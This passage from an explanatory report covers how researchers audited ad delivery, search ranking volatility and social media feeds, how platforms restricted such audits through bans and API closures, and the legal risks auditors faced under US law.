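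Meta had also extended VRS to job and credit ads voluntarily, without publishing targets for them. When the researchers labelled the hair product ad as housing, its audience was about 43% to 44% Black. With the job or credit label it was 55% to 60% Black, close to the 60% to 65% with no label. The test used only one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that VRS changed the audience much less where no court required it.

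The Guidehouse reports could not have revealed most of this, because they cover only housing ads and do not include costs. Outsiders see data only for the ads they buy, so they cannot check whether Meta met its targets across all housing ads. In January 2023, when the parties told the court they had agreed on the targets, they set the court's oversight to end on 27 June 2026. Researchers can repeat the paired test without that oversight for as long as Meta keeps the housing label.

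### Rulings in 2025

Other organisations have used similar tests outside the United States. AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit, reproduced Ali and colleagues' findings with European audiences in 2020. Global Witness, a campaign group, later ran job ads in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa. The television station KVIA reported that Facebook showed the mechanic ads mostly to men and the preschool teacher ads mostly to women.

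These experiments led to complaints in the Netherlands and France. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Meta should have monitored and corrected its algorithm (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). The institute put the burden of proof on Meta, which failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate. In October, the French rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, found indirect sex discrimination, but Meta rejected the finding (Reuters, 2025, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*).

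The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, is suing Meta in Washington, DC, alleging that Facebook and Instagram steer for-profit college ads towards Black users and public college ads towards white users. The lawsuit cites an academic study that used pairs of college ads, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law.

Meta asked the court to dismiss the case under Section 230, a US law that protects internet companies from liability for what other people publish on their services. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* rejected that argument in July 2025. Judge Yvonne Williams reasoned that the alleged harm came from how Meta directed the ads, not from what the advertisers had put in them. Ali and colleagues had drawn the same distinction between targeting and delivery in 2019. At this stage the judge had to assume the allegations were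 true, so the order does not establish that Meta discriminated.

### Why the method lasted

Several of the feed audits proved hard to repeat within a few years, but the tests of ad delivery used much the same tools from 2019 to 2025. Ali and colleagues uploaded lists of North Carolina voters, paid for ads and read the results in Facebook's standard reports, and Imana and colleagues did the same six years later. Advertisers need stable tools for buying ads and reports on who saw them, so a platform could not easily remove either without harming its customers. The auditors also needed no special permission and no fake accounts, which most platforms forbid, because they were paying customers using the official interface. An auditor who pays for access to a language model is in the same position.

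This design also makes results easier to compare over time. Two ads that run at the same moment for the same audience face the same competition, so in each audit, researchers can compare the two ads with each other without knowing how many women were online that day or what other advertisers were bidding.

Buying ads has drawbacks too. The 2021 audit took several months to prepare and cost nearly $5,000, and an earlier study of political ads cost up to $13,000. Repeating such audits often enough to follow a trend would be expensive, and Imana and colleagues suggested that platforms give auditors a discount. Auditors also had to rely on the platform's own figures because they had no independent way to count who saw their ads, and they had to work around whatever the reports left out, such as race on Facebook and gender on LinkedIn.

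## What can a daily index of search ranking changes detect?

Audits that bought ads gave researchers clean comparisons but cost too much to repeat every day. Companies that sell tools for search engine optimisation (SEO), which means getting websites to rank higher, have run a much simpler daily test since at least 2012. They search for the same keywords, compare the results with the previous day's, and publish a volatility index, a single number for how much the rankings moved.

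The people who follow a daily index of ranking changes mostly run or promote websites. If a shop's page drops from second place to ninth, the owner wants to know whether Google changed its rankings for everybody or something is wrong with the shop's own site. Google made 516 changes to its search engine in 2010, according to the marketing firm Hive Digital's notes on a 2012 conference talk, and more than 3,200 in 2018, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *We Made Over 3,200 Changes With 654,680 Experiments In Search Last Year* (2019). Google's latest published count, in *Improving Search with rigorous testing*, is 4,781 launches in 2023, or about 13 a day. Google's John Mueller later guessed that the 2024 total was similar, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Says They Launch Thousands Of Updates Every Year*.

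These counts overstate how often the rankings change. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Launched 2,453 Changes In 2017* notes that some launches are small design tweaks, and that Google gives no separate figure for changes to its algorithm. Even so, Google announces few of its ranking changes. Its status dashboard lists only eight ranking updates from August 2025 to August 2026. Google tells site owners that it announces core updates, the broad changes it makes several times a year, but not smaller ones, because they aren't widely noticeable.

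### How MozCast works

SEOmoz, a software company now called Moz, launched its index, MozCast, in the summer of 2012. Peter Meyers, who created it, presented the daily number as a temperature in a weather report. Search Engine Roundtable's *SEOmoz Tries To Automate Google Update Notifications With MozCast* (2012) quotes the method:

1. SEOmoz chose 1,000 keywords by hand. It avoided keywords with obvious local intent and spread the rest evenly across five bands of search volume.
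2. Every 24 hours, its software collected the top ten ordinary Google results for each keyword, at roughly the same time and from the same location.
3. The software compared each top ten with the previous day's and gave the keyword a change score, called Delta10.
4. It averaged the scores across all 1,000 keywords and multiplied the average by 28.

temperature = 28 × average Delta10

An average day scored about 70°F, which corresponds to an average Delta10 of 2.5. The multiplier only makes the number look like a temperature.

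The quoted method does not include the formula for Delta10 or the rule for scoring a page that leaves the top ten. If a page falls from tenth place to eleventh, a rule that counts places would add one point, while a rule with a fixed penalty for leaving the list might add ten. A score of 2.5 therefore does not necessarily mean that pages moved two and a half places on average, and outsiders could not rebuild the index from this description.

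By February 2022, Moz was tracking 10,000 keywords a day. If keywords moved independently, tracking ten times as many would cut the random error in the average to about a third. A larger sample does not reduce errors that affect every keyword at once, such as a fault in the software.

### Real changes and false alarms

According to Hive Digital's notes, 79.7% of the results pages that Meyers tracked changed on a normal day in May and June 2012. To test whether his index could detect an unusual day, he compared 12 May, an ordinary day, with 24 April, when Google released its Penguin update, and found a clear difference.

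The index also jumped more on 18 June 2012 than it had for Penguin, although Google said there had been no update that day. Google was making more than one change a day on average, so it presumably meant that none was big enough to name.

The index's normal daily variation hides small changes. Suppose an update affects ten of the 1,000 keywords and raises the Delta10 of each by 5. The average rises by 0.05 and the temperature by 1.4 degrees. Normal days ranged from the high 60s to the low 70s, so nobody would notice the increase.

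MozCast's best-known false alarm came in June 2013, when it reported a record 113 degrees. If the multiplier was still 28, the average Delta10 was about 4.0. The average alone could not show how widespread the movement was. It would be the same whether every keyword scored 1.5 points more than usual or 300 keywords scored 5 points more and the rest scored as usual.

Search Engine Roundtable's *MozCast Shows Huge Google Update But SEOs Don't Agree* (2013) reported that two rival indices, SERPs.com and SERP Metrics, showed a normal day. The forums where site owners usually complain about lost rankings were quiet, and dozens of people discussing the record there said they had seen no change. MozCast then rose to 120 that Friday. Meyers offered a possible explanation but warned that he might never know for sure.

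A change large enough to set a record should have shown up in the other two indices too, which suggests that the alarm was false. But it may have been real. Google's Matt Cutts had said that an update was rolling out over several weeks, and MozCast may have detected a part of it that affected few of the people on the forums.

In another case, Meyers did find the cause of high readings. Google had made subtle changes to the code of its results pages, which forced his team to change how it collected the data. He explained in a forum thread, *MozCast metrics*, that the readings were a fluke of the new collection method. In the index, a change in the measuring software had looked the same as a change in Google's rankings.

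MozCast's two "weather stations", A and B, gave Meyers a partial safeguard against such errors. Their readings usually agreed closely, like those of the duplicate accounts that Hannák and colleagues used. In the summer of 2012 the readings diverged for several days and peaked on different dates, as Meyers told users in *MozCast.com*, a thread started by activitysuper. This was a reason not to trust either peak. But both stations ran the same code and would both give wrong readings if Google changed its page layout, so comparing MozCast with other companies' indices is a stronger test.

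### Comparing one index with another

The Semrush Sensor, from another SEO software company, also checks a fixed set of keywords every day. Semrush's *How is the Sensor score calculated?* explains that the score starts from the Levenshtein distance between yesterday's results and today's, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one list into the other. Semrush then normalises this distance to a scale from 0 to 10, but doesn't say exactly how. Martech Zone describes scores of 2 to 5 as normal, 5 to 8 as a possible algorithm update and 8 to 10 as a probable major one.

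Two indices can disagree when they use the same data. Suppose the top page disappears from a list of ten, the other nine each move up one place, and a new page comes in at the bottom. The Levenshtein distance is 2, for one deletion and one insertion. An index that adds up the places each page moved would count at least nine. If the new page had taken first place instead and the other nine had kept their positions, the Levenshtein distance would be 1, and those nine pages would add nothing to the other index. Meyers saw the first pattern on the day of the Penguin update, when far more sites rose than fell because a few near the top had dropped out and everything below them had moved up.

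Analysts look at many indices together. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Ranking Volatility Heating Up April 23rd* (2026) showed charts from 12 trackers, including MozCast and Semrush, and a Wiredboard chart that plots several trackers' scores together. Most signs of change that day came from the trackers, while site owners seemed busy with other things.

Site owners' complaints are the other main check. Barry Schwartz, the founder of Search Engine Roundtable, had followed the forums by hand before MozCast existed. In *Google Search Ranking Volatility Heated October 24th* (2026), he noted that many trackers had jumped while site owners were reporting changes in their traffic, and concluded from this that Google had probably adjusted its rankings.

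Agreement between trackers, even twelve of them, is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all collect their data from Google's results pages and the same problem can make them all wrong. Schwartz made that October judgement when Google was blocking many trackers and feeding some of them altered results, as he had reported in *Third-Party Google Rank Tracking Not Fully Working Now* (2026).

The forums have weaknesses too. When Schwartz asked people on X about an update in November 2026, some replied with charts from well before it began. People who have just heard about an update are more likely to blame it for any drop in traffic. A site's own visitor numbers would be a better check because they do not depend on scraping Google, but they also vary with the season and the news.

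### Dating a change

A daily index can detect a change in search rankings but give a misleading date for it. Google released its Panda 3.9 update in July 2012, but MozCast's reading for the official release day was among the lowest of that period. Meyers said the same thing had happened three times in two months. He thought Google released some updates in a single day and adjusted others over several days.

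The November 2026 core update followed a similar course. Google announced it on Tuesday 10 November, but the trackers showed the most movement on Saturday 14 November, according to *Google November 2026 Core Update Ranking Volatility* (Schwartz, 2026). Even then, the movement was smaller than usual for a core update, which Schwartz attributed partly to the blocking of the trackers. *Check Your Nov. 18 Rank Data Before Blaming The Core Update* (Southern, 2026) reported that one tracker received only about a tenth of its usual results for hours during the update. The rollout finished on 24 November. Schwartz would normally expect a second wave, but wrote in *Google November 2026 Broad Core Update Is Done Rolling Out* (2026) that it had either not happened or gone unnoticed.

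Google advises site owners to wait at least a week after a core update ends and then compare that week with one from before the update began. This comparison works without knowing the exact day rankings changed, but only if no other update falls in either week. In March 2026, Google started a spam update on the 24th and a core update on the 27th, so a baseline from the week before the core update would have included the spam update.

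Long rollouts also make it easy to match a spike with the wrong cause. Google's dashboard gives durations for seven of its eight listed updates, ranging from less than a day to almost 27 days. They total about 93 days, or a quarter of the year. If an index jumped on a random day for an unrelated reason, there would be roughly a one in four chance that an announced update was under way.

Advance notice of ranking changes would make it easier to test an index. In June 2026, the UK's competition regulator introduced requirements for Google that include giving notice before significant ranking changes (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Give Notice Before Significant Ranking Changes*). Google cited those rules when it announced its December 2026 core update in advance, which it rarely does. *Google Search Ranking Volatility Calm Before The Storm* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that most trackers showed little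 volatility on 29 November. Analysts could use such a calm period as a baseline and check whether each index rises once the rollout begins.

### A month above 100 degrees

In 2017, a Moz user pointed out that MozCast had been above 100 degrees for a whole month. Meyers replied that he could not tell whether Google's results had become permanently less stable or his own data collection had become noisier (*Can we discuss Moz's Forecast?*, thread started by TaylorRHawkins). He had found none of the obvious errors.

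Another user asked whether the new level should become the baseline. Meyers explained that the public number was absolute, meaning it did not depend on the surrounding days. Moz also had unpublished versions based on moving averages, but he had found that most smoothed the data too much.

The baseline affects which changes an index can reveal. The table uses invented figures for an index that normally reads 70, and compares each day's reading with either 70 or the average of the previous 30 days.

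| What happens | Compared with a fixed 70 | Compared with the previous 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The index jumps to 105 for one day | 35 above normal that day | 35 above normal that day |
| The index rises to 105 and stays there | 35 above normal every day | 35 above normal at first, and back to normal after 30 days |
| The index rises by one degree a week for a year | 52 above normal by the end | About 2 above normal throughout |

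A fixed baseline keeps daily readings comparable over the long term, but after a lasting rise in volatility it triggers an alert every day. If the baseline moves with recent data, the index can flag the next sudden change but may never flag a gradual one. Search Engine Roundtable reported in April 2026 that some trackers had recalibrated after a long period of high volatility. A reading of 5 may not mean the same thing before and after such an adjustment, so comparing the two requires the original data and the date of the adjustment. Anyone running a daily tracker of language models must also choose between a fixed and a moving baseline.

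The right baseline can also differ by subject. Meyers said that 65 degrees might be a hot day for searches about consumer electronics and a cool one for real estate. A single average can hide a large change in one industry if rankings in the others change little.

### Explaining a change

Meyers had hoped that MozCast would help people work out what Google had changed. By 2017 he could still identify which keywords or categories had moved most, but he wrote that inferring from this how the algorithm had changed was "nearly impossible", because too many other things changed every day, including things outside the algorithm. He was considering giving up the focus on daily movement and using a larger set of keywords, updated less often, to study specific features of the results pages.

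Meyers had already learned more from narrower measurements than from the temperature. In June 2012 he noticed that the top ten results came from a smaller variety of websites. Diversity fell by 2.6%, and some sites gained additional places on the same page. Google never acknowledged this change, which people in the industry called Bigfoot, and Meyers suspected it was an unintended effect of Penguin. His data were much stronger evidence for the fall in diversity than for that explanation.

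Later analysts have had the same difficulty. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Ranking Algorithm Volatility* discussed whether Google's new Gemini 3 models had caused a burst of ranking changes in November 2025, which the author doubted. The article also listed five earlier bursts since the start of October, some with names the author had invented, such as the "Movember update". Google's dashboard shows no ranking update under way on any of those dates. The bursts may well have reflected real changes at Google, but the names make them sound better understood than they were.

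Google's confirmation of an update often adds little information about what changed. It described the November 2026 update only as a regular one meant to show people more relevant and satisfying content. It was more specific about the December update, mentioning better handling of long, complex questions and better personalised results. An index could miss the first improvement if it tracks short keywords, and the second if it runs searches without a user's history.

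The companies behind the indices have a commercial reason to promise explanations. On its sales page for the Sensor, Semrush offers to help customers "find reasons behind changes", and it sends alerts when rankings move sharply. It is more careful on its help page, *Is a high or very high score bad for me?*, where it explains that a high score only means that rankings have moved a lot, and that a site is as likely to rise as to fall. It also suggests connecting the Sensor to its Position Tracking tool to get a personal score for the customer's own keywords. Dramatic readings attract more attention to such products than quiet ones do. This does not show that any company inflates its scores, and Meyers openly questioned whether his own index was still useful, but outsiders cannot check for inflation when the formula is secret.

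## How did platforms limit outside audits?

When Google blocked rank trackers in 2026, the companies that ran them lost some of their data and had reason to doubt the rest. Academics and journalists had faced similar problems on social media for years. Platforms disabled their accounts, closed the interfaces they relied on and changed web pages in ways that broke their software. The platforms usually cited privacy or abuse, and these concerns were often valid, but the restrictions left gaps and errors in the evidence.

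### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

In early 2017, people could see a political ad on Facebook only if it appeared in their own feed. That September, ProPublica released a browser extension that let volunteers share the ads they saw. In 2019, Facebook blocked the tool from collecting information about ad targeting, according to The Markup's *Facebook vs. Independent Research* (2021). Researchers at New York University (NYU) later took over the project and in March 2020 launched their own extension, Ad Observer, which about 16,000 people installed.

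By then Facebook had a public Ad Library of political ads, but it did not show how advertisers had targeted them. Ad Observer collected this targeting information and also let the researchers check whether the library was complete. Laura Edelson, who led the project, estimated that Facebook caught about 90% of the political ads that advertisers had not declared. The rest, hundreds of thousands of ads, were missing from the library.

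Facebook demanded in October 2020 that the team stop collecting data, and in August 2021 it disabled the accounts of Edelson, her colleague Damon McCoy and others. Clark (2021), a product director at Facebook, gave the company's reasons in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*, writing that the extension scraped Facebook against its terms, evaded its detection systems and collected data about people who had not installed it. He added that the researchers had declined the company's offer of more comprehensive targeting data. He also cited a privacy order from the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

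The FTC rejected that last argument within days. In *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, Levine (2021) told Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. According to ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban*, Facebook had meanwhile changed its explanation, saying the researchers had violated its privacy terms rather than the order that had prompted those terms.

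The privacy argument is harder to settle. Mozilla's *Why Facebook's claims about the Ad Observer are wrong* reports that Mozilla reviewed the extension twice before recommending it and found that it collected no personal posts or information about friends. Edelson said the "users" whose data Facebook wanted to protect were advertisers, whose pages are public. But Stratechery's *Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory, Facebook's FTC Decrees, Tradeoffs and Politics* points out that the extension had access to information about volunteers' friends, who had never agreed to take part. Both accounts can be true, because an extension can read a whole page and save only the ads. The friends' privacy would then depend on the researchers' code, which was open to inspection by anyone but outside Facebook's control.

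The bans did little to address this problem, because the extension kept working. But the researchers had used their personal accounts to reach Facebook's own research tools, so they lost access to the Ad Library's data interface and to CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts. The team's public website, the Ad Observatory, which got most of its data from the Ad Library, shut down, as did a private tool that civil society groups used to monitor misinformation and hate.

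More than two dozen other researchers and journalists lost data they had received through the project, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Researchers, NYU, Knight Institute Condemn Facebook's Effort to Squelch Independent Research*. Edelson and McCoy (2021) wrote in *Facebook is obstructing our work on disinformation. Other researchers could be next* that they had to suspend studies of vaccine misinformation, distrust in elections and the January 2021 Capitol riot.

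The Knight Institute, which represented the researchers, noted that Facebook acted hours after Edelson told the company about the Capitol riot study. Facebook had threatened action ten months earlier, so the study was probably not the only reason, though it could have affected the timing.

### The end of AlgorithmWatch's Instagram project

AlgorithmWatch lost its Instagram monitoring project, although no accounts were banned. In March 2020 it released a browser add-on that collected volunteers' Instagram feeds, and about 1,500 people installed it. The results suggested that Instagram encouraged people to post pictures showing certain kinds of bodies, and that politicians reached more people if their pictures contained no text. Facebook, which owns Instagram, denied both claims and called the research flawed.

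In May 2021, Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the add-on used in its Instagram study broke Facebook's ban on automated collection. Facebook also argued that the project violated European data protection law, because volunteers' feeds contained pictures from people who had not agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch replied that its server deleted such data on arrival. It took Facebook's mention of "more formal engagement" as a threat to sue, and ended the project on 13 July because it could not risk a court case. In a statement to Engadget, published in *Researchers shut down Instagram study following backlash from Facebook*, Facebook denied making such a threat.

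Whatever Facebook intended, AlgorithmWatch deleted the data it had collected for the project, although its media partners kept anonymised versions. A researcher checking whether Instagram still favours the same pictures would have very little earlier data for comparison.

### Banned accounts on TikTok

When Mosnar and colleagues repeated earlier TikTok audits in early 2025, TikTok banned five of their simulated users towards the end of the test and 15 more after it. The paper's scenarios called for roughly 40 accounts, so the bans affected a substantial share of them. In Italy, TikTok banned accounts so quickly that the team gave up auditing there. The bans were probably a routine defence against bots, and there is no sign that TikTok singled out the researchers.

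Mosnar and colleagues attribute the stricter enforcement to platforms' efforts against coordinated manipulation, including foreign influence campaigns. They also found that some of their own accounts may have looked suspicious because the accounts connected through servers that were not in the country the provider had advertised.

Most of TikTok's later bans hit accounts that had only watched videos, without liking or following. If TikTok had quietly restricted those accounts before banning them, that alone could have made their feeds differ from the others. The study has no direct evidence that this happened, but such restrictions could have affected its most prominent result, which was about the effect of watching videos.

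Restricting an account can affect an audit's findings. The researchers compared TikTok accounts in the United States with accounts that appeared to be in Germany, France, Romania and Ukraine. TikTok flagged the German account as suspicious, and the account could not complete all four sessions. The researchers thought the smaller number of videos might explain why its feed was unusually similar to the American ones, so the similarity may not mean that TikTok treats the two countries alike.

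### The loss of research interfaces

Researchers who get data through a platform's API have the platform's permission and don't need to simulate users or scrape data, but the platform can end their research by closing the API. *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) dates the first major closure to 2018, when Facebook restricted its main API after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz app.

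Twitter had been the easiest large platform to study. On 2 February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought it, the company announced that free access to its API would end a week later. Musk blamed abuse by "scammers & opinion manipulators", according to *Twitter API Changes Set to Disrupt Public Interest Research* (Hendrix, 2023). A former employee told Dang, a Reuters journalist, that the company was ending free access because it urgently needed to raise revenue and cut costs.

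Academics had been able to collect about 10 million tweets a month for free. Under Twitter's new prices, one million tweets a month cost $5,000. Twitter had also offered researchers a cheap sample of 10% of all tweets, or about a billion a month. Nieman Lab reported that the most expensive new plan supplied 80% fewer tweets for about 400 times the price. By 2026 the company, now called X, limited access to two million posts a month, according to NetLab UFRJ's *The Data Transparency Crisis*.

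In September 2023, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 researchers at Reuters' request. They reported 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones, 27 that had moved to another platform and 47 still under way. The disrupted projects included work on hate speech, child safety and disinformation. Most respondents cited Twitter's API changes as their reason for stopping or pausing work. The coalition campaigns for data access, and researchers who had lost theirs may have been more likely to reply, so the results can't be used to estimate what share of all Twitter research stopped.

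Some of the damage is visible in individual projects:

- Researchers were checking whether Twitter enforced its own advertising rules when they lost free access partway through data collection. *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) explains that Twitter also removed the field they had used to identify ads.
- Work on detecting automated accounts had to rely on old data. According to *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), researchers can no longer reliably test whether their detection methods work on current accounts.
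- Media Cloud, a research tool for tracking news and online discussion, switched off its Twitter and Reddit searches, as it explained in *Update to Tooling* (2023). Reddit had restricted its API soon after Twitter.

Most of this research was about what people posted, and an API does not show how an algorithm ranks posts for a particular user. The closures still made audits of ranking harder, because when a feed becomes more partisan, an auditor needs to know whether users were posting more partisan material at the time. Data on all posts, or a large random sample, could help answer that question, which TikTok auditors could not answer.

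In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that covered public posts on Facebook and Instagram, mostly from larger pages and groups. Meta said its replacement, the Meta Content Library, would meet new transparency rules and the company's own privacy standards. NetLab UFRJ found that the library performed poorly and did not let researchers export data. The change interrupted many studies of public debate on the two platforms, according to Mimizuka and colleagues.

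YouTube's API once made it easy for researchers to follow recommendations from one video to the next, and they used it to map possible routes from mainstream commentary to the far right. Efstratiou and colleagues say that such studies multiplied on YouTube mainly because its API supported them, and that it no longer does. This change mattered less for studies of personalisation, which already relied on simulated users or volunteers.

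### Changes to web pages and search results

A platform can unintentionally break the software that auditors use to collect data. Mosnar and colleagues repeatedly had to repair theirs because TikTok changed its page code, and those changes may have been ordinary product development. Such changes disrupt an audit just as a deliberate block would, except that nobody announces them and the software may keep running while recording the wrong data.

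Google acted deliberately against automated collection in 2025. In January it began requiring JavaScript, code that runs in the user's browser, to show search results. It said this would protect the service against bots and spam. In September it removed an option to display 100 results on one page, saying only that it had never formally supported it.

A rank tracker that had collected the top 100 results with one request now needed ten. Companies could pay for the extra requests or collect fewer results. If a tracker stopped at the 20th result, a page in 40th place would disappear from its reports even though its position on Google had not changed. The change mattered less for an index based on the top ten results, as MozCast was at its launch.

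Many site owners also reported a sudden fall in impressions, the number of times their pages appeared in search results, in Google's own Search Console. Google had probably been counting the trackers' automated searches. Every time a tracker loaded 100 results, even the page in 90th place gained an impression that no person had seen. If so, the lower figures were more accurate, although the drop would look like a collapse in visibility on a chart.

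The reports of distorted data are therefore credible, but they describe two different problems. Trackers could no longer collect lower results, and site owners' statistics no longer included visits from trackers. Neither problem means that Google changed its ranking. The interference in 2026 was more serious because some trackers apparently received altered results. These can fill a database with plausible errors, which are harder to notice than the gaps left by blocked requests.

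### Telling a broken audit from a changed algorithm

A small fault in a collector can produce a difference as large as those auditors look for. Suppose Google redesigns the top result and a collector no longer recognises it. Yesterday the collector saved ten links, and today it saves nine of the same ten. The Jaccard index is 9/10, or 0.9, which is about the overlap between one day's Google results and the next in the study by Hannák and colleagues. An auditor who looked only at the index would see normal daily variation, or might blame Google for the collector's fault.

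A duplicate control would not reveal this fault, because both accounts would miss the same link. Auditors need separate integrity checks on the data they collect.

| What goes wrong | What it can look like | A check |
|---|---|---|
| A redesign hides a result from the collector | The search engine has dropped the result | Save whole pages and compare a sample by hand |
| The platform quietly restricts an account | The algorithm has stopped personalising | Compare the account's feed with those of ordinary users |
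| The platform does not register a like or follow | Likes or follows have no effect | Compare the script's log with the platform's own record |
| The platform blocks one test group more than another | The groups receive different content | Report how many accounts in each group succeeded |
| The platform's official data are incomplete | Some posts or ads have become rarer | Compare with data collected independently |

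When Mosnar and colleagues compared their logs with TikTok's records, they found a reason to doubt their own finding that watching now mattered more than following. But a platform's official data can be wrong too. Mimizuka and colleagues recount that Facebook gave academics a large data set through a programme called Social Science One, and that production errors were later found to have left out half of it. AlgorithmWatch says that almost half of the British ads in Facebook's Ad Library disappeared in December 2019, days before a general election. Someone who relied on the library alone might have concluded that parties had cut their advertising. The NYU extension offered an independent check on this kind of error, because its data came from what volunteers saw.

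If an apparent change begins at the same time as a software update, a wave of bans or a new page layout, the auditor should suspect the collector first. Checking this requires a dated log of every change to the collector and every failed request. Where possible, the auditor can also run the old and new versions of the collector side by side for a while to measure any jump between them.

### The platforms' case

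Platforms have good reasons to restrict automated access. A thousand fake accounts could belong to a researcher, a spammer or a government trying to influence an election, and they may behave in much the same way in each case. Scraping can also collect personal information on a scale the people who posted it never expected. The Cambridge Analytica scandal showed the danger of trusting outsiders with data, and Facebook's 2019 settlement with the FTC over it cost the company $5 billion.

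Regulators have asked for some of these defences. Baker McKenzie's *ICO joins cross-border call to social media companies on data scraping* describes a joint statement in which privacy regulators told social media companies to use several layers of protection against scraping. Sixteen data protection regulators backed a follow-up, according to *Part 1* (2024) from Technology's Legal Edge, which stressed that personal data remain protected by law even when publicly visible. A platform that allowed unrestricted scraping could therefore get into trouble with regulators.

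These arguments support having defences more than they support every use of them. The FTC said Facebook could have made an exception for the NYU team, and Mozilla makes such exceptions for good-faith security research on its own products. Twitter's new prices may have discouraged some abuse, but they also hurt people who were trying to detect it. Kaicheng Yang, who led development of the bot detector Botometer, told Hendrix that many bot makers didn't depend on the API, while researchers like him did.

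How quickly a platform closes access also matters. Libby Hemphill, a professor at the University of Michigan, told Hendrix that she understood Twitter's need to make money but that a week's notice was "ridiculous". With a few months of overlap, researchers could have collected the same data through the old and new routes and measured the difference. The overlap would have cost Twitter some revenue but would not have required it to lower its defences permanently.

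Mosnar and colleagues want platforms to offer researchers an exemption for legitimate audits. This would make bans less likely, but auditors would presumably have to tell the platform which accounts were theirs, and the platform could then show those accounts something different from what it shows everyone else. Auditors would need another way, such as a panel of real users, to check that the test accounts were getting normal treatment.

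### Access in 2026

Researchers' access to platform data was still getting worse in 2026, according to the Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce, an expert group set up by the British research programme Smart Data Research UK. *Final report* (Gardener, 2026) summarises the conclusions the taskforce published in September. Platforms had restricted or withdrawn research tools, which made it harder to study online harms or find out whether measures against them worked. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026), by the taskforce report's lead author, describes scraping as one of the few remaining ways to collect public data independently.

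The Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce exists to promote access to platform data, and its leaders are researchers who would benefit from that access. Its *Social Media Data Access to Reduce Online Harms* (2026) is therefore partly advocacy, but it gives specific examples. Megan Wood explains that the long-running health study Born in Bradford asks children how much time they spend online each day. Their answers cannot show what they saw. Katharine Dommett, who co-chairs the taskforce, says that researchers often cannot establish who is active in an election campaign or whether campaign material is authentic. Researchers who turn to scraping also risk legal action.

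The Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce (2026) told a parliamentary committee in written evidence in March that platforms sometimes change data without notice or withdraw it entirely, which limits long-term research. It recommended giving accredited researchers a formal right to request data, and asked the government to include AI systems in the new access rules.

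## What legal risks did auditors face?

AlgorithmWatch ended its Instagram project because it could not risk a court case, so no judge decided whether the project was legal. American platforms have mostly sued companies that scrape for profit, not researchers. But researchers use many of the same techniques, so the rulings in those cases affect them too.

### The three main claims

| Claim | What the accuser must show | Who can bring it | What is at stake |
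|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) | Someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or went beyond it, and obtained information | Federal prosecutors, or a company with losses of at least $5,000 | Prison or fines in a criminal case; compensation and a court order in a civil one |
| Breach of the terms of service, under state contract law | The auditor agreed to the terms and broke them, which caused a loss | The platform | Compensation, or an order to stop |
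| Circumvention, under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) | Someone bypassed a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work | Anyone the circumvention injured | $200 to $2,500 for each act |

One audit can lead to all three claims. A simulated user may break a ban on fake accounts, a script that gets past a captcha may count as circumvention, and the platform can argue that either one made the access unauthorised. Researchers worried most about the CFAA because it could make an audit a crime. Section 1201 also carries criminal penalties, but only for violations that are wilful and for financial gain.

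### Why the criminal risk fell

In 2008, federal prosecutors charged a Missouri woman, Lori Drew, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) over a fake MySpace profile that broke the site's terms of service. A jury convicted her of misdemeanours, and the judge later threw out the verdict. Auditors who created fake profiles for research could not rule out similar charges.

Christian Sandvig, whose 2014 paper had set out five audit designs, sued the US government in 2016 over whether breaking a website's terms of service was a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). His fellow plaintiffs included Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, who had worked on a study of Google personalisation and wanted to create fictitious profiles on hiring websites to test for racial and gender discrimination. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), Judge John Bates decided that breaking a public website's terms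 does not by itself violate the CFAA. He reasoned that otherwise every website could write its own criminal law. Because the planned research was not a crime, he dismissed the case as moot and did not rule on whether the First Amendment protected it.

*Sandvig v. Barr* was the decision of a single trial judge and did not bind other courts. The Supreme Court took up a related question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. Six of the nine justices held that he had not violated the CFAA. They reasoned that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse access they already have. The majority compared access to a gate that is either up or down,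 but a footnote left open whether the gate has to be technical, such as a password, or could be a term in a contract.

In May 2022, the Justice Department changed its charging policy to tell prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. It also gave examples of conduct that does not justify charges on its own, such as creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing and rental websites. A later administration could reverse this policy, and companies can still bring civil claims.

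*hiQ v. LinkedIn* narrowed the CFAA more than any other civil case. hiQ Labs collected public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which workers might leave. LinkedIn ordered it to stop in 2017, and hiQ asked a court to preserve its access. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, sided with hiQ in 2019 and again in 2022, after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider the case in light of *Van Buren*. It reasoned that a public web page has no access barrier, so scraping it probably isn't access without authorisation. The ruling was preliminary, but it greatly reduced the CFAA risk for search audits and other work on public pages.

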